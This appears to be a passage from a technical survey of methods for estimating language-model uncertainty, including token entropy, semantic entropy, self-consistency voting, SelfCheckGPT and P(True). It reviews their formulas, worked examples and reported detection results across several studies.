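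Moslonka and colleagues report that the detector sometimes flags uncertainty about style or sentence structure, especially at the beginning of an answer, where the model could start with "Paris" or "It's Paris". It also misses errors the model makes with high confidence. They did not test it on long answers or multi-step reasoning.

### Long chains of reasoning

Many current models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and they have little uncertainty about most of the tokens in it. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) collected over a million tokens that Qwen3-8B wrote at T = 1 while solving competition mathematics problems. About half had an entropy below 0.01, and only a fifth had one above 0.672. Entropy was lowest for word endings and pieces of code or formulas, and highest for words such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose", which often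 introduce a new step.

The words chosen at high-entropy positions affect whether the model solves a problem. It solved fewer problems when Wang and colleagues lowered the temperature only at those positions than when they lowered it only at the others. But choosing between ways to continue a proof isn't the same as lacking knowledge, and many high-entropy positions don't involve even that kind of choice. *Emergent Hierarchical Reasoning in LLMs through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that fewer than 10% of high-entropy tokens help plan the solution, while many reflect variations in phrasing or calculation. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) gives an example where the model could write either "company" or "company's".

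According to *Mitigating Overthinking in Large Reasoning Language Models via Reasoning Path Deviation Monitoring* (2026), the 60% of tokens with the lowest entropy contribute almost nothing to the total entropy, and the average over the whole chain roughly measures how often transition words occur. A cautious writing style that uses "wait" often could raise this average as much as real difficulty does.

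The way entropy changes along the chain may be more informative than its average. In *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"*, Grünefeld, Højer and colleagues (2026) recorded token entropy and two other uncertainty measures in the reasoning of five small models. They trained classifiers on each series' early, middle and late averages, its slope, and how closely it followed a straight line. In correct chains, uncertainty generally started lower and fell more steeply. On school mathematics problems, a simple classifier reached AUROCs between 0.727 and 0.807, and for the best model the first 300 tokens were nearly enough. On a set of logic puzzles, the AUROC for two of the five models was 0.55 or less, barely better than chance.

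Zhao (2026), in *Entropy Trajectory Shape Predicts LLM Reasoning Reliability*, measured uncertainty about the final answer instead of the next token. Qwen2.5-7B wrote one chain of reasoning for each of 300 school mathematics problems. After every step, Zhao sampled five continuations at T = 0.7 and computed the entropy of their final answers. In 221 chains, this entropy never rose by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next. Of those chains, 68.8% ended in the right answer, compared with 46.8% of the other 79. The total fall in entropy did not predict whether the answer was right, partly because some chains settled quickly on a wrong one.

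The 22-point gap depends on the settings. Sampling the continuations at other temperatures between 0.3 and 1 gave gaps of 14 to 23 points, and three further runs with different random seeds gave gaps of 5 to 14. On the full set of 1,319 problems, the gap was 11.5 points. That figure is probably the better guide for this kind of problem, because the model got about 90% of the full set right but only 63% of the first 300. On 500 harder problems, the gap was 33 points. Even in the first run, whether the entropy ever rose predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.59, and 69 of the 221 chains with steadily falling entropy were wrong.

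Token entropy calculated at T = 1 still depends on the sampling temperature, because that temperature affects the earlier tokens on which each prediction is conditioned. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, sampled 1,024 solutions per problem at each of twelve temperatures from 0.1 to 1.2 and computed mean token entropy from the unscaled logits. For Qwen3-4B, mean entropy rose with the sampling temperature, because the model is less certain how to continue a text that contains improbable tokens.

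On easy and medium problems, entropy rose much faster with temperature in wrong solutions than in correct ones. Correct solutions had lower entropy than wrong ones at high temperatures, but higher entropy at low temperatures. A rule that favours low-entropy solutions could therefore work at T = 1 and fail at a lower temperature, even with the same model and problem. On one hard problem, where only 2 of the 1,024 solutions were correct, the correct ones did not reliably have lower entropy. Two solutions are very little evidence, but any hard problem will yield few correct solutions, and hard problems are where a way to recognise them would be most useful.

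### Token entropy as a sign of missing knowledge

The survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that token entropy, like other entropies, can't distinguish a forgotten fact from a fair coin toss. *Kernel Token Contradiction* attributes this to the formula ignoring what the candidate tokens mean. Grünefeld and colleagues go further, classifying token entropy as aleatoric and estimating epistemic uncertainty separately, from how strongly a probability would respond to small changes in the model's weights. By this estimate, epistemic uncertainty was generally higher in the steps of wrong reasoning chains than in those of correct chains, but it was lower in wrong final answers than in correct ones. They suggest that the model reached a familiar-looking answer through poorly supported steps, but acknowledge that the approximations behind the estimate can't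 be strictly verified.

Token entropy can reflect missing knowledge even when it is labelled "aleatoric". Moslonka and colleagues wrote 50 questions about an 81-page financial report and had four models answer them with and without the relevant pages. The basic entropy score distinguished the two conditions with AUROCs between 0.731 and 0.910. Because the researchers removed the information deliberately, this is more direct evidence about missing knowledge than a correlation between entropy and errors. However, the study used only one document, and the difference in entropy may partly reflect models wording their answers differently when they have no source to copy from.

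High token entropy is good evidence of missing knowledge when the token is part of a factual claim and the leading candidates, such as "Canberra" and "Sydney", would give the answer different meanings. If the candidates are "Paris" and "It", the same entropy may reflect only a choice of phrasing. Distinguishing the two cases requires looking at the candidates, or letting the model finish the alternative answers and comparing their meanings.

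## Semantic entropy: uncertainty measured on meanings

Semantic entropy measures uncertainty without counting differences in wording. A program samples several complete answers to one question, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes the entropy over the groups instead of the strings. Kuhn and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, and Farquhar and colleagues revised it in 2024 to detect confabulations.

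### From answers to clusters

The program first samples M answers, usually ten, from one model with one prompt, changing only the random seed. It then checks which answers mean the same thing using two-way entailment, which holds when the truth of each answer guarantees the truth of the other. "The capital of France is Paris" and "Paris is the capital of France" pass this test. "Paris" alone isn't a statement and entails nothing, so the program puts the question in front of both answers before comparing them.

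A second language model makes the comparisons. Kuhn and colleagues used a small model trained to label a pair of texts as entailment, contradiction or neutral. For sentence-length answers, Farquhar and colleagues preferred to ask GPT-3.5 whether one answer entails the other, because its judgments agreed well with human raters' judgments.

The program clusters the answers one at a time. The first answer starts a cluster, and the program compares each later answer, in both directions, with the first member of every existing cluster. An answer that matches joins that cluster, and one that matches none starts a new cluster. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but this method needs only nine comparisons if all ten mean the same thing.

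The probability of a cluster c, given the question x, is the sum of the probabilities of the answers s in it. Semantic entropy is the entropy of the clusters:

p(c | x) = sum_(s in c) p(s | x)

SE(x) = −sum_c p(c | x) ln p(c | x)

These sums should cover every answer the model could give, but the program has only M samples. Farquhar and colleagues therefore divide each cluster's total by the total for all sampled answers, so the shares add up to one. They also use length-normalised probabilities, which can add up to more than one without this division.

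A discrete version ignores token probabilities and uses the share of sampled answers in each cluster. Farquhar and colleagues devised it for models such as GPT-4, whose interface didn't report token probabilities at the time.

Suppose a model gives ten differently worded answers to the question about the capital of Australia. Six mean Canberra, three mean Sydney and one means Melbourne. The probabilities in the table are invented.

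| Cluster | Answers | Share of answers | Sum of length-normalised probabilities | Share of the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 6 | 0.6 | 3.0 | 0.667 |
| Sydney | 3 | 0.3 | 1.2 | 0.267 |
| Melbourne | 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.067 |

The discrete semantic entropy is 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90 nats. The version with probabilities gives 0.80 nats, because in this example the model also assigned higher probabilities to its Canberra answers. Counting strings instead of meanings would give ln 10, or 2.30 nats, as it would for any ten differently worded answers, even if all of them meant Canberra.

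The two versions of semantic entropy usually perform about equally well. In one test in *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026), the standard version had an AUROC of 0.787 on TriviaQA and 0.842 on BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, while the discrete version had 0.788 and 0.840. But the discrete version has a coarse scale. Ten answers can form only 42 combinations of cluster sizes, and the lowest value above zero is 0.33 nats, for a split of nine to one.

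The 2023 paper instead averaged −ln p(c | x) over the clusters, which gives a rare meaning as much weight as a common one. With shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the result is 1.34 nats instead of 0.90. In a blog post on the revised method, Farquhar and colleagues report that weighting each cluster by its probability worked much better. They also fixed token-handling bugs that had made the 2023 results worse than they should have been.

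### Splitting long answers into claims

A biography makes many claims, so two sampled biographies will rarely mean exactly the same thing. Resampling one sentence at a time doesn't solve this, because the model may write about the person's family in one sample and their profession in the next. Farquhar and colleagues point out that this variation reflects uncertainty about the order of the facts, not about the facts themselves.

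Their solution is to turn each claim into questions. A language model first splits the text into separate factual claims. For each claim, it writes six questions that the claim could answer, without revealing the claim. The original model then answers each question three times, as briefly as possible. The program computes the discrete semantic entropy of these three answers together with the original claim, and averages the result over the six questions. If more than half the answers to a question contain phrases such as "unknown" or "not available", the program assigns the maximum entropy.

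To test this, Farquhar and colleagues had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people who have Wikipedia pages but little other coverage online. The biographies contained 150 claims, 45 of which the researchers found to be false. Semantic entropy separated the false claims from the true ones considerably better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was true, with or without first showing it the regenerated answers. But when the system rejected the most uncertain fifth of the claims or more, the remaining claims were slightly more accurate with the method that showed GPT-4 the regenerated answers than with semantic entropy.

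The procedure needs 18 new answers per claim, or about 130 per biography, plus model calls to write the questions and compare meanings. Farquhar and colleagues found that the questions were the main source of errors, because some missed the obvious point of the claim. Such a question can produce varied answers about something the biography never mentioned.

### Results in 2023 and 2024

Kuhn and colleagues tested semantic entropy on OPT, a family of base models that was already well behind the best models of 2023. With ten samples per question, the largest version they used, OPT-30B, gave these results:

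| | TriviaQA | CoQA |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct meanings, questions answered correctly | 1.89 | 1.27 |
| Distinct meanings, questions answered wrongly | 3.89 | 1.77 |
| AUROC of semantic entropy | 0.83 | 0.77 |
| AUROC of the number of distinct meanings | 0.79 | 0.66 |

The model gave about twice as many distinct meanings on the TriviaQA questions it got wrong as on those it got right, as one would expect if it was often guessing. But grouping by meaning added little to length-normalised predictive entropy, which had an AUROC of 0.80 on TriviaQA and 0.75 on CoQA. Many of the answers were single words or short phrases, which leave little room for rewording.

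Farquhar and colleagues made the test harder by asking for full sentences. They used six chat models, from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, on five sets of questions about trivia, general knowledge, biology and school mathematics, without any supporting passages. Averaged over these 30 combinations, the AUROCs were:

| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.790 |
| P(True) | 0.698 |
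| Naive entropy | 0.691 |
| Trained probe | 0.687 |

Naive entropy is the length-normalised entropy of the strings. For P(True), the researchers showed the model its own sampled answers, asked whether one of them was true, and measured the probability of "True". The probe was a classifier trained on labelled examples to predict from the model's internal activations whether an answer was right. It did even worse when the training and test questions came from different sets. Semantic entropy needs no labelled examples, and its average score stayed between 0.78 and 0.81 across model families and sizes.

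Its lead over naive entropy was about 0.10, compared with less than 0.03 in the 2023 tests. The longer answers probably account for part of the difference, since there are more ways to say the same thing in a sentence. In the test from *Embedding Semantic Entropy*, the lead over predictive entropy was 0.16 on biomedical questions but less than 0.01 on arithmetic problems, where the answer is a number.

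Farquhar and colleagues drew two further conclusions. The first was that models have more information about their own ignorance than their replies to direct questions suggest, because the spread of answers predicted errors better than asking the model did. But P(True) improved with model size, so this gap may have closed in stronger models. The second was that confabulations were a principal kind of error, because semantic entropy detected more errors than the probe did, even though it detects only arbitrary errors and a probe can in principle detect every kind. However, the probe was a simple classifier trained on at most 400 questions from each set, and a better one might have detected more.

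### Clustering errors

Semantic entropy can't be more reliable than the judgments about which answers mean the same thing. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a model answering "When was BSkyB's digital service launched?" Two sampled answers were 1 October 1998 and one was only 1998. The full date entails the year but not the reverse, so the answers went into two clusters. Their discrete entropy is 0.64 nats, which suggests a confabulation, although all three are correct.

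The opposite error, clustering answers that should be kept separate, also occurs. Farquhar and colleagues found a case in which "brain" and "central nervous system" ended up in the same cluster when the question was which organ encephalitis inflames. The two terms are often close enough to count as the same answer, but not for that question. Whether two answers are equivalent depends on what the person asking wants to know, and no general test of entailment can fully account for this.

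For the claims in biographies, Farquhar and colleagues used a looser test, which counts two answers as equivalent if at least one entails the other and neither contradicts the other. This would put "1998" and "1 October 1998" together. But this relation isn't transitive, so the entropy can depend on the order in which the model gave its answers. For example, "1998" is equivalent to both "1 October 1998" and "3 May 1998", which contradict each other. If "1998" comes first, both dates join its cluster and the entropy is zero. If "1 October 1998" comes first, "1998" joins it, "3 May 1998" starts a new cluster, and the entropy is 0.64 nats.

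Even under the strict test, the clusters can depend on the order of comparison because the judgments are imperfect. Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this, though they rarely saw it cause trouble. They checked 300 judgments by hand for each set of questions and found that 92.7% were correct on TriviaQA and about 95% on CoQA. Accuracy fell to 61% at a temperature of 1.5, where many answers were nonsense.

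Even an accuracy of 92.7% can still produce many errors in the final score. Suppose ten differently worded answers all mean the same thing, and each of the nine necessary comparisons independently has a 7.3% chance of error. The chance of at least one false split is then about 49%, and one such split raises the discrete entropy from 0 to 0.33 nats. Real errors are probably not independent, and word-for-word repetitions are easy to match, so the actual rate should be lower. False splits will still be more common when answers are long and varied, which is also when grouping by meaning is most useful.

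Several newer methods avoid the yes-or-no decision. Li and Du (2026), in *Soft-Community Kernel Rényi Spectrum for Semantic Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, argue that real answers are rarely strictly equivalent. They score the similarity of each pair of answers from 0 to 1 and let an answer belong partly to several groups. "1998" could then be close to both dates without making the dates close to each other. In their tests on question answering, this gave more stable estimates than hard clustering when samples were few or the similarity judgments were noisy. The method requires additional choices, such as how many groups to allow and how to combine two measures of similarity, and its result is harder to interpret than the entropy of a list of meanings.

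### The bias from few samples

Ten answers can easily miss a meaning. If a model gives a particular wrong answer 10% of the time, the chance that it never appears in ten samples is 0.9^10, or 35%. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026), a study of programs written by language models, gives a formula for how many samples it takes to rule out other meanings when every answer so far has fallen into one cluster:

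k = ln δ / ln(1 − ε), rounded up

Here ε is the total probability of other meanings that one wants to rule out, and δ is the acceptable risk of being wrong. To be 95% confident that other meanings have a total probability of at most 10%, one needs 29 agreeing answers, and for at most 1%, one needs 299. With ten agreeing answers, one can be 95% confident only that the total is below about 26%. A semantic entropy of zero over ten answers is therefore compatible with a model that would give an answer with a different meaning one time in five.

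Missing meanings also bias the estimate downwards, since the formula treats the sampled clusters as the only ones. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) measured this bias by comparing estimates from ten answers with estimates from a hundred. With ten answers, both the discrete version and the version that uses token probabilities were too low on average.

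Their correction comes from ecology, where researchers estimate how many species live in a forest from the animals they catch. If many species were caught only once, others were probably missed. The Good–Turing estimate of coverage, the probability that the next sample belongs to a species already seen, is 1 − f/n, where f is the number of species seen once and n is the number of samples. In the example of the Australian capital, only Melbourne appears once, so the estimated coverage is 0.9.

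The Chao–Shen estimator of entropy first multiplies each cluster's share by this coverage, which turns 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.54, 0.27 and 0.09 and leaves 0.1 for unseen meanings. It then divides each cluster's contribution to the entropy by the chance that a meaning with that adjusted probability would appear at least once in ten samples. For a probability of 0.09 this chance is 61%, so Melbourne's contribution rises from 0.22 to 0.35 nats to make up for equally rare meanings that didn't appear. The corrected entropy is 1.06 nats instead of 0.90.

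The correction fails in two cases that matter in practice. If all ten answers agree, the estimated coverage is 1 and the corrected entropy is still zero, even if the model would sometimes give a different answer. If every answer has a different meaning, the estimated coverage is 0 and the formula breaks down. McCabe and colleagues therefore combine the correction with a second estimate of the number of meanings, computed from the entailment probabilities between all pairs of answers.

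Their combined estimator had the lowest error in all 20 combinations of five models and four sets of questions. The table shows the mean squared error for Gemma 3 12B, measured against the estimate from a hundred answers.

| Questions | Uncorrected | Chao–Shen | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| SQuAD 2.0 | 0.18 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| BioASQ | 1.79 | 1.10 | 0.69 |

The errors on BioASQ are large. A mean squared error of 1.79 corresponds to a typical error of about 1.3 nats, and an estimate from ten samples can't exceed 2.30 nats. But the reference values are also estimates, based on a hundred answers, and they contain the same clustering errors.

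Correcting the bias helped detect wrong answers, but perhaps less than these figures suggest. Underestimation tends to be worst for questions with many meanings, whose estimates are already high, so correcting it may hardly change how the questions rank. McCabe and colleagues found the combined estimator ranked above the other versions of semantic entropy. Two estimates of the number of distinct meanings did better still, even though they ignore how often each meaning occurs.

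Ciosek, Felicioni and Ghiassian (2025), in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, tried to get the same accuracy from fewer answers. Their program starts with an estimate of how many meanings a question is likely to have, based on 200 other questions, and updates it with each new answer. Unlike simple counting, it also uses the fact that a meaning must be at least as probable as all the distinct strings sampled for it put together. If the first answer is "Canberra" and that string has a probability of 0.95, the other meanings can share at most 0.05, so the entropy must be low and even a single sample is informative. The program stops sampling as soon as its entropy estimate is precise enough, so easy questions use fewer answers than hard ones.

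On average, this method needed 59% as many answers as the version by Farquhar and colleagues to reach the same AUROC. It helps most when there are very few answers. With Llama 3.2 3B on questions that people had typed into Google, it raised AUROC from the discrete version's 0.640 to 0.728 with two answers, and from 0.732 to 0.760 with five. Needing fewer answers matters because semantic entropy takes roughly ten times as much compute as a single answer, including the comparisons, according to Farquhar and colleagues.

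### Performance on newer models

Results since 2025 are much less consistent than the 2024 averages. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, compared semantic entropy with a trained probe on four small models released in 2024 and 2025. The AUROCs on TriviaQA were:

| Model | Semantic entropy | Trained probe |
|---|---|---|
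| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 |

Semantic entropy still detects errors well on three of these models. On Qwen3, however, the probe detected errors that semantic entropy missed, which weakens the earlier argument that most errors are confabulations. A large share of Qwen3's answers had near-zero entropy, including both right answers and wrong ones that the model repeated in every sample. Combining the two scores generally worked better than using either alone.

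Phillips and colleagues also show that a respectable AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable filter. A developer might want a system that refuses uncertain questions and gets at most 15% of the rest wrong. For Ministral 8B on BioASQ, no entropy threshold met this target unless the system refused nearly every question, because too many of the lowest-entropy answers were wrong.

The results for commercial models are worse. In *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models*, Villani, Deshpande and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on eight sets of questions with mostly short answers. The table gives the average AUROC over the eight sets for two of the models. Kernel language entropy resembles semantic entropy but uses graded similarity instead of clusters.

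| Score | Llama 3 8B | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity of one answer | 0.660 | 0.674 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.637 | 0.578 |
| Discrete semantic entropy | 0.655 | 0.624 |
| Kernel language entropy | 0.675 | 0.640 |

On GPT-4o-mini, the perplexity of a single answer beat semantic entropy on all eight sets, with a fraction of the computation. Some of the individual figures are uncertain, because a model that gets only 4% of 500 questions wrong makes 20 errors to detect. Over all ten models, a score that Villani and colleagues computed from the token entropies of one answer beat semantic entropy in 72% of comparisons, but the difference in average rank was not statistically significant.

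Ciosek and colleagues got a more favourable result with Mistral Small 24B, a model from January 2025. With five answers per question, discrete semantic entropy had AUROCs from 0.688 to 0.866 on four question sets and beat the log-probability of a single answer on all four. They closely followed the procedure of Farquhar and colleagues, while Villani and colleagues used greedy answers and marked answers differently, so the models may not be the only reason for the disagreement.

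Three studies report very different AUROCs for Llama 3.2 3B on TriviaQA, so the set-up clearly matters a lot. Phillips and colleagues found 0.884, and Ciosek and colleagues found 0.775 with five answers. *Does the Ranking Hold?* (2026), which tested compressed models that can run on a phone or laptop, reports 0.691. There the model got only 12 of 200 questions right, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.499 to 0.859. A simple comparison of the words in the sampled answers scored 0.836 on this model. On a Qwen model of the same size, semantic entropy scored slightly higher than the word comparison, at 0.892 against 0.873. With so few right answers, neither difference is reliable, but both are consistent with comparing meanings adding little when answers are short.

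Some developers now treat semantic entropy as one signal among many. On the benchmark in *BEACON* (2026), semantic entropy alone had an AUROC of only 0.595, while a detector that combined it with 30 other features reached 0.825. There is less evidence about the strongest current models. Phillips and colleagues tested no model larger than 8 billion parameters and warn that bigger models may fail in different ways.

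### Which kind of uncertainty semantic entropy measures

Farquhar and colleagues describe the errors they detect as "caused by a lack of LLM knowledge", which would make the uncertainty epistemic. But they also say that their analysis doesn't distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty, and that doing so would improve the method. Ciosek and colleagues also chose not to distinguish the two in their estimator.

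The tests support describing semantic entropy in terms of missing knowledge mainly because they use datasets such as TriviaQA, where most questions have one right answer, so answers that differ in meaning usually include wrong ones. McCabe and colleagues more cautiously describe semantic entropy and related measures as indicators of "semantic diversity" rather than direct measures of factual error.

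## Agreement among repeated answers

Like discrete semantic entropy, several other methods need only the text of the sampled answers, so anyone who can ask a commercial model the same question several times can use them. Some compare only the final answers, while others compare single sentences or whole texts.

### Voting over reasoning paths

Self-consistency began as a way to get more right answers, and its use as a measure of uncertainty was a by-product. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, proposed it for problems that a model solves by writing out its reasoning. A program samples many solutions at a temperature above 0, extracts the final answer from each, and returns the most common one:

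answer = argmax_a sum_i 1(a_i = a)

Here a_i is the final answer of solution i, and 1(a_i = a) is 1 if that answer is a and 0 otherwise. The vote share is the number of votes for the winning answer divided by the number of solutions. If 26 of 40 solutions give the answer 25, the vote share is 0.65. The program compares only final answers, so two solutions can agree even if their reasoning differs.

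Voting among 40 solutions per problem raised the accuracy of PaLM-540B, a large Google model of the time, from 56.5% to 74.4% on a set of school mathematics problems. Wang and colleagues also noticed that answers with a higher share of the votes were more often right, and suggested using a low share as a sign that the model doesn't know the answer.

Giving more weight to solutions with a higher length-normalised probability produced almost the same accuracy as a plain count, at 74.1%. The model assigned similar probabilities to right and wrong solutions, so the weights hardly differed. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) tested seven ways of weighting votes by confidence on eight newer models and five sets of problems. Weighting did not significantly improve on a plain count in any of the 280 combinations.

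### Why a known answer should recur

One problem in the 2022 tests asks for the distance between two stops on Henry's 60-mile bike trip, one after 20 miles and the other 15 miles before the end. PaLM's greedy answer was 40, because it did not subtract the last 15 miles. One sampled solution subtracted both distances from 60 and got 25. Another placed the second stop at mile 45, subtracted 20, and also got 25. Correct methods all lead to 25, but a model can make many different mistakes, which usually lead to different numbers.

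*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, points out that the right answer can therefore win even if most solutions are wrong. Suppose a model gets the right answer 30% of the time and spreads the rest evenly over 14 wrong ones, 5% each. Out of 40 solutions, about 12 will be right, and each wrong answer will get about two votes. The winner is almost certainly right, even though its vote share is only about 0.3.

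For facts that need no reasoning, a model that hasn't learned the answer splits its probability among several answers, as in the example of Canberra and Sydney. *SelfCheckGPT* (Manakul, Liusie and Gales, 2023) compares two prompts: a model will nearly always continue "Lionel Messi is a" with "footballer", but may continue "John Smith is a" with a different profession in each sample.

Both arguments depend on wrong answers differing from one another. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) states the condition in terms of the vote margin, which is the probability of the right answer minus that of the most probable wrong one. In the example with 14 wrong answers, the margin is 0.25. If the margin is negative, taking more samples makes the vote more likely to pick a wrong answer. Nobody can compute the margin without knowing the right answer, so a high vote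 share alone can't show that the margin is positive. Multiple-choice questions are a difficult case because, with four options, the wrong votes can be split among only three answers.

Recent tests suggest that the condition often fails on hard questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) measured the rank correlation between agreement and the correctness of the majority answer in twelve combinations of model and question set. The correlation was positive in all twelve but never above 0.6. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the questions where at least 80% of its answers agreed.

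Small models did no better in *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026), which also used hard science problems. On the problems where answers agreed most, a Qwen model's most common answer was right 52.5% of the time and a Llama model's only 28.6%. The Llama model was right more often where its answers agreed least. Vote share is a much better guide to correctness on school mathematics than on questions near the limit of a model's ability.

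### Checking each sentence against other samples

Voting requires short answers that a program can match. For longer texts, Manakul and colleagues proposed SelfCheckGPT, which checks one sentence at a time. The model first writes a main text at T = 0, and then 20 more texts from the same prompt at T = 1. The program compares each sentence of the main text with each of the 20 samples. In the most accurate version, it shows a language model the sentence and one sample, and asks whether the sample supports the sentence. The sentence's score is

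S = (1/N) sum_n x_n

where N is the number of samples and x_n is 0 for "yes", 1 for "no" and 0.5 for anything else. If 12 of the 20 samples fail to support a date of birth and the other 8 support it, the sentence scores 0.6.

Another version replaces the yes-or-no question with a small classifier's estimate of the probability that the sample contradicts the sentence. A different version measures how closely the sentence resembles the most similar sentence in each sample, and another checks whether the samples lead to the same answers to multiple-choice questions about the text. The version that needs the least computation counts words to find the one in the sentence that is rarest across all the samples, on the theory that a name or date found in only one text is probably invented.

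The original test used 238 biographical and similar articles written by GPT-3. Human annotators found mistakes in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. For each method, the table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, which measures how reliably a high score picks out false sentences, and the correlation between the articles' average scores and the annotators' averages. A random score would get an area of 0.73, the share of false sentences.

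| Method | Area under precision-recall curve | Correlation with annotators |
|---|---|---|
| Highest surprisal in the sentence | 0.875 | 0.578 |
| Rarest word | 0.856 | 0.647 |
| Contradiction classifier | 0.925 | 0.741 |
| Asking a language model | 0.934 | 0.783 |

Comparing texts worked better than using GPT-3's own token probabilities, except that the word count was slightly worse at finding false sentences. But using a language model to check an article against 20 samples takes about 160 calls, because articles averaged eight sentences. Four samples were nearly enough, with a correlation of 0.765.

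Manakul and colleagues also replaced the samples with the first paragraph of the subject's Wikipedia article. This barely improved the detection of false sentences overall, with a score of 0.936. A harder task was to find entirely false sentences in articles that were not completely made up. The Wikipedia paragraph scored 0.653 on this task, compared with 0.532 for the model's own samples and 0.297 for chance. The samples seem to substitute well for an encyclopaedia when the model knows nothing about the subject, but less well when it mixes facts with inventions.

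### Graded similarity

Lin, Trivedi and Sun (2023), in *Generating with Confidence*, compare whole answers without sorting them into clusters. Their program samples m answers, usually 20, and gives each pair a similarity w_ij between 0 and 1. One choice is the Jaccard similarity, the number of words two answers share divided by the number of different words in both together. Another is the probability, according to a small classifier, that one answer entails the other, averaged over both directions. The uncertainty U of the question is the average distance between answers, and the confidence C_i in an answer is its average similarity to all the answers, including itself:

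U = 1 − (1/m²) sum_ij w_ij

C_i = (1/m) sum_j w_ij

Vote share and similarity can give conflicting results for the same question. *LLMs as Implicit Imputers* (van Buuren, 2026) reports the five answers below, which GPT-4o-mini gave when asked for the theme of Super Bowl 50 without any background text. The correct answer is "Golden anniversary". The last column uses Jaccard similarity.

| Answer | Times given | Share of votes | Confidence from similarity |
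|---|---|---|---|
| Celebration of Champions | 2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Celebration of greatness | 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Legacy Game | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Broncos vs. Panthers | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The winning vote share is 0.4, and the average distance is 0.64. Suppose the model had instead said "golden anniversary" twice and "golden anniversary game", "golden anniversary season" and "golden anniversary celebration" once each. The vote share would still be 0.4 under exact matching, but the average distance would fall to 0.28. Similarity is the better measure here because the five answers are almost the same.

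But word overlap also counts "Celebration of greatness" as partly similar to a different theme because both contain "celebration" and "of". It would give "The answer is 25" and "The answer is 40" a similarity of 0.6, although they contradict each other. Vote share treats them as different, and so would a good entailment classifier.

Lin and colleagues found that the choice of similarity measure mattered more than the formula for combining the similarities. Entailment worked best, and the absence of contradiction worked less well. When one model was asked why the plague in Athens was so devastating, for example, it gave answers such as "a large flock of birds" and "because they were", which don't contradict each other but are mostly useless.

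To test the scores, they discarded the most uncertain questions first and averaged the accuracy on the rest over all possible cut-offs. The table gives this average for TriviaQA.

| Ordering of the questions | LLaMA | LLaMA 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.612 | 0.762 |
| Number of distinct meanings | 0.788 | 0.914 |
| Semantic entropy (2023 version) | 0.792 | 0.940 |
| Average distance, using entailment | 0.853 | 0.931 |
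| Perfect | 0.870 | 0.965 |

Average distance came close to the best possible result on LLaMA without using the model's probabilities. Keeping only the more certain half of the questions raised accuracy from 62% to about 90%. On LLaMA 2, semantic entropy did slightly better. Even three samples gave useful scores. None of these methods works at T = 0.

### Showing the model its own samples

P(True), which did worse than semantic entropy in the 2024 tests, scores an answer by having the model judge it. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) introduced it in two forms. In the basic form, the model gets a question and one of its own answers, and chooses between "(A) True" and "(B) False". The score is the probability the model gives to "(A)", so the method needs either token probabilities or many repeated judgments.

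In the second form, the program samples five answers at T = 1 and shows the model all of them as "brainstormed ideas" before asking whether one of them is correct. The paper's example asks who was the third president of the United States. The ideas are James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington, and the model must judge James Monroe. It can use both the fact that Jefferson came up twice and what it learned about the presidents in training. In principle it could reject an answer that all five samples share, whereas a vote share would give that answer the highest possible score.

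Seeing the samples improved the judgments considerably on trivia, arithmetic and other tasks with short answers, but less on programming and on written solutions to mathematics problems. Without worked examples in the prompt, the scores were poorly calibrated and mostly close to 50%. Adding twenty examples helped a lot. Larger models generally judged their own answers better.

P(True) did poorly on the older models that Lin and colleagues tested. On their scale, it scored only 0.650 for LLaMA on TriviaQA, and for OPT it scored 0.203, worse than the 0.258 for a random ordering. A model has to be fairly capable before its judgment of its own answers adds anything to a count of them.

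### Removing the information

Most tests of agreement check whether it predicts errors. Van Buuren tested the link with knowledge more directly, by removing information and checking whether the answers varied more. The study used 400 passages from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions, with one question per passage. GPT-4o-mini answered each question with the full passage, the first half, the first 30%, the first 10%, and no passage at all. At each level it gave ten answers of one to three words at T = 0.7.

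The entropy of the answers rose steadily as the passage got shorter, and accuracy fell. With the full passage, the answers had about 81% less entropy than without it. Because the experimenter controlled how much text the model saw, this is good evidence that missing information causes disagreement. This experiment resembles the earlier one with a financial report, but measures whole answers instead of tokens.

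Vote share also fell, but much more slowly than accuracy. Among 148 questions that depended heavily on the passage, accuracy without it was 5%, while the average vote share was 0.52. Van Buuren concludes that entropy is the better measure. This contrast may exaggerate entropy's advantage, since the study selected these questions partly for having high entropy without the passage. Across all 400 questions, with half the passage available, entropy explained 24% of the variation in accuracy and vote share explained 19%. Both measures use the same ten answers.

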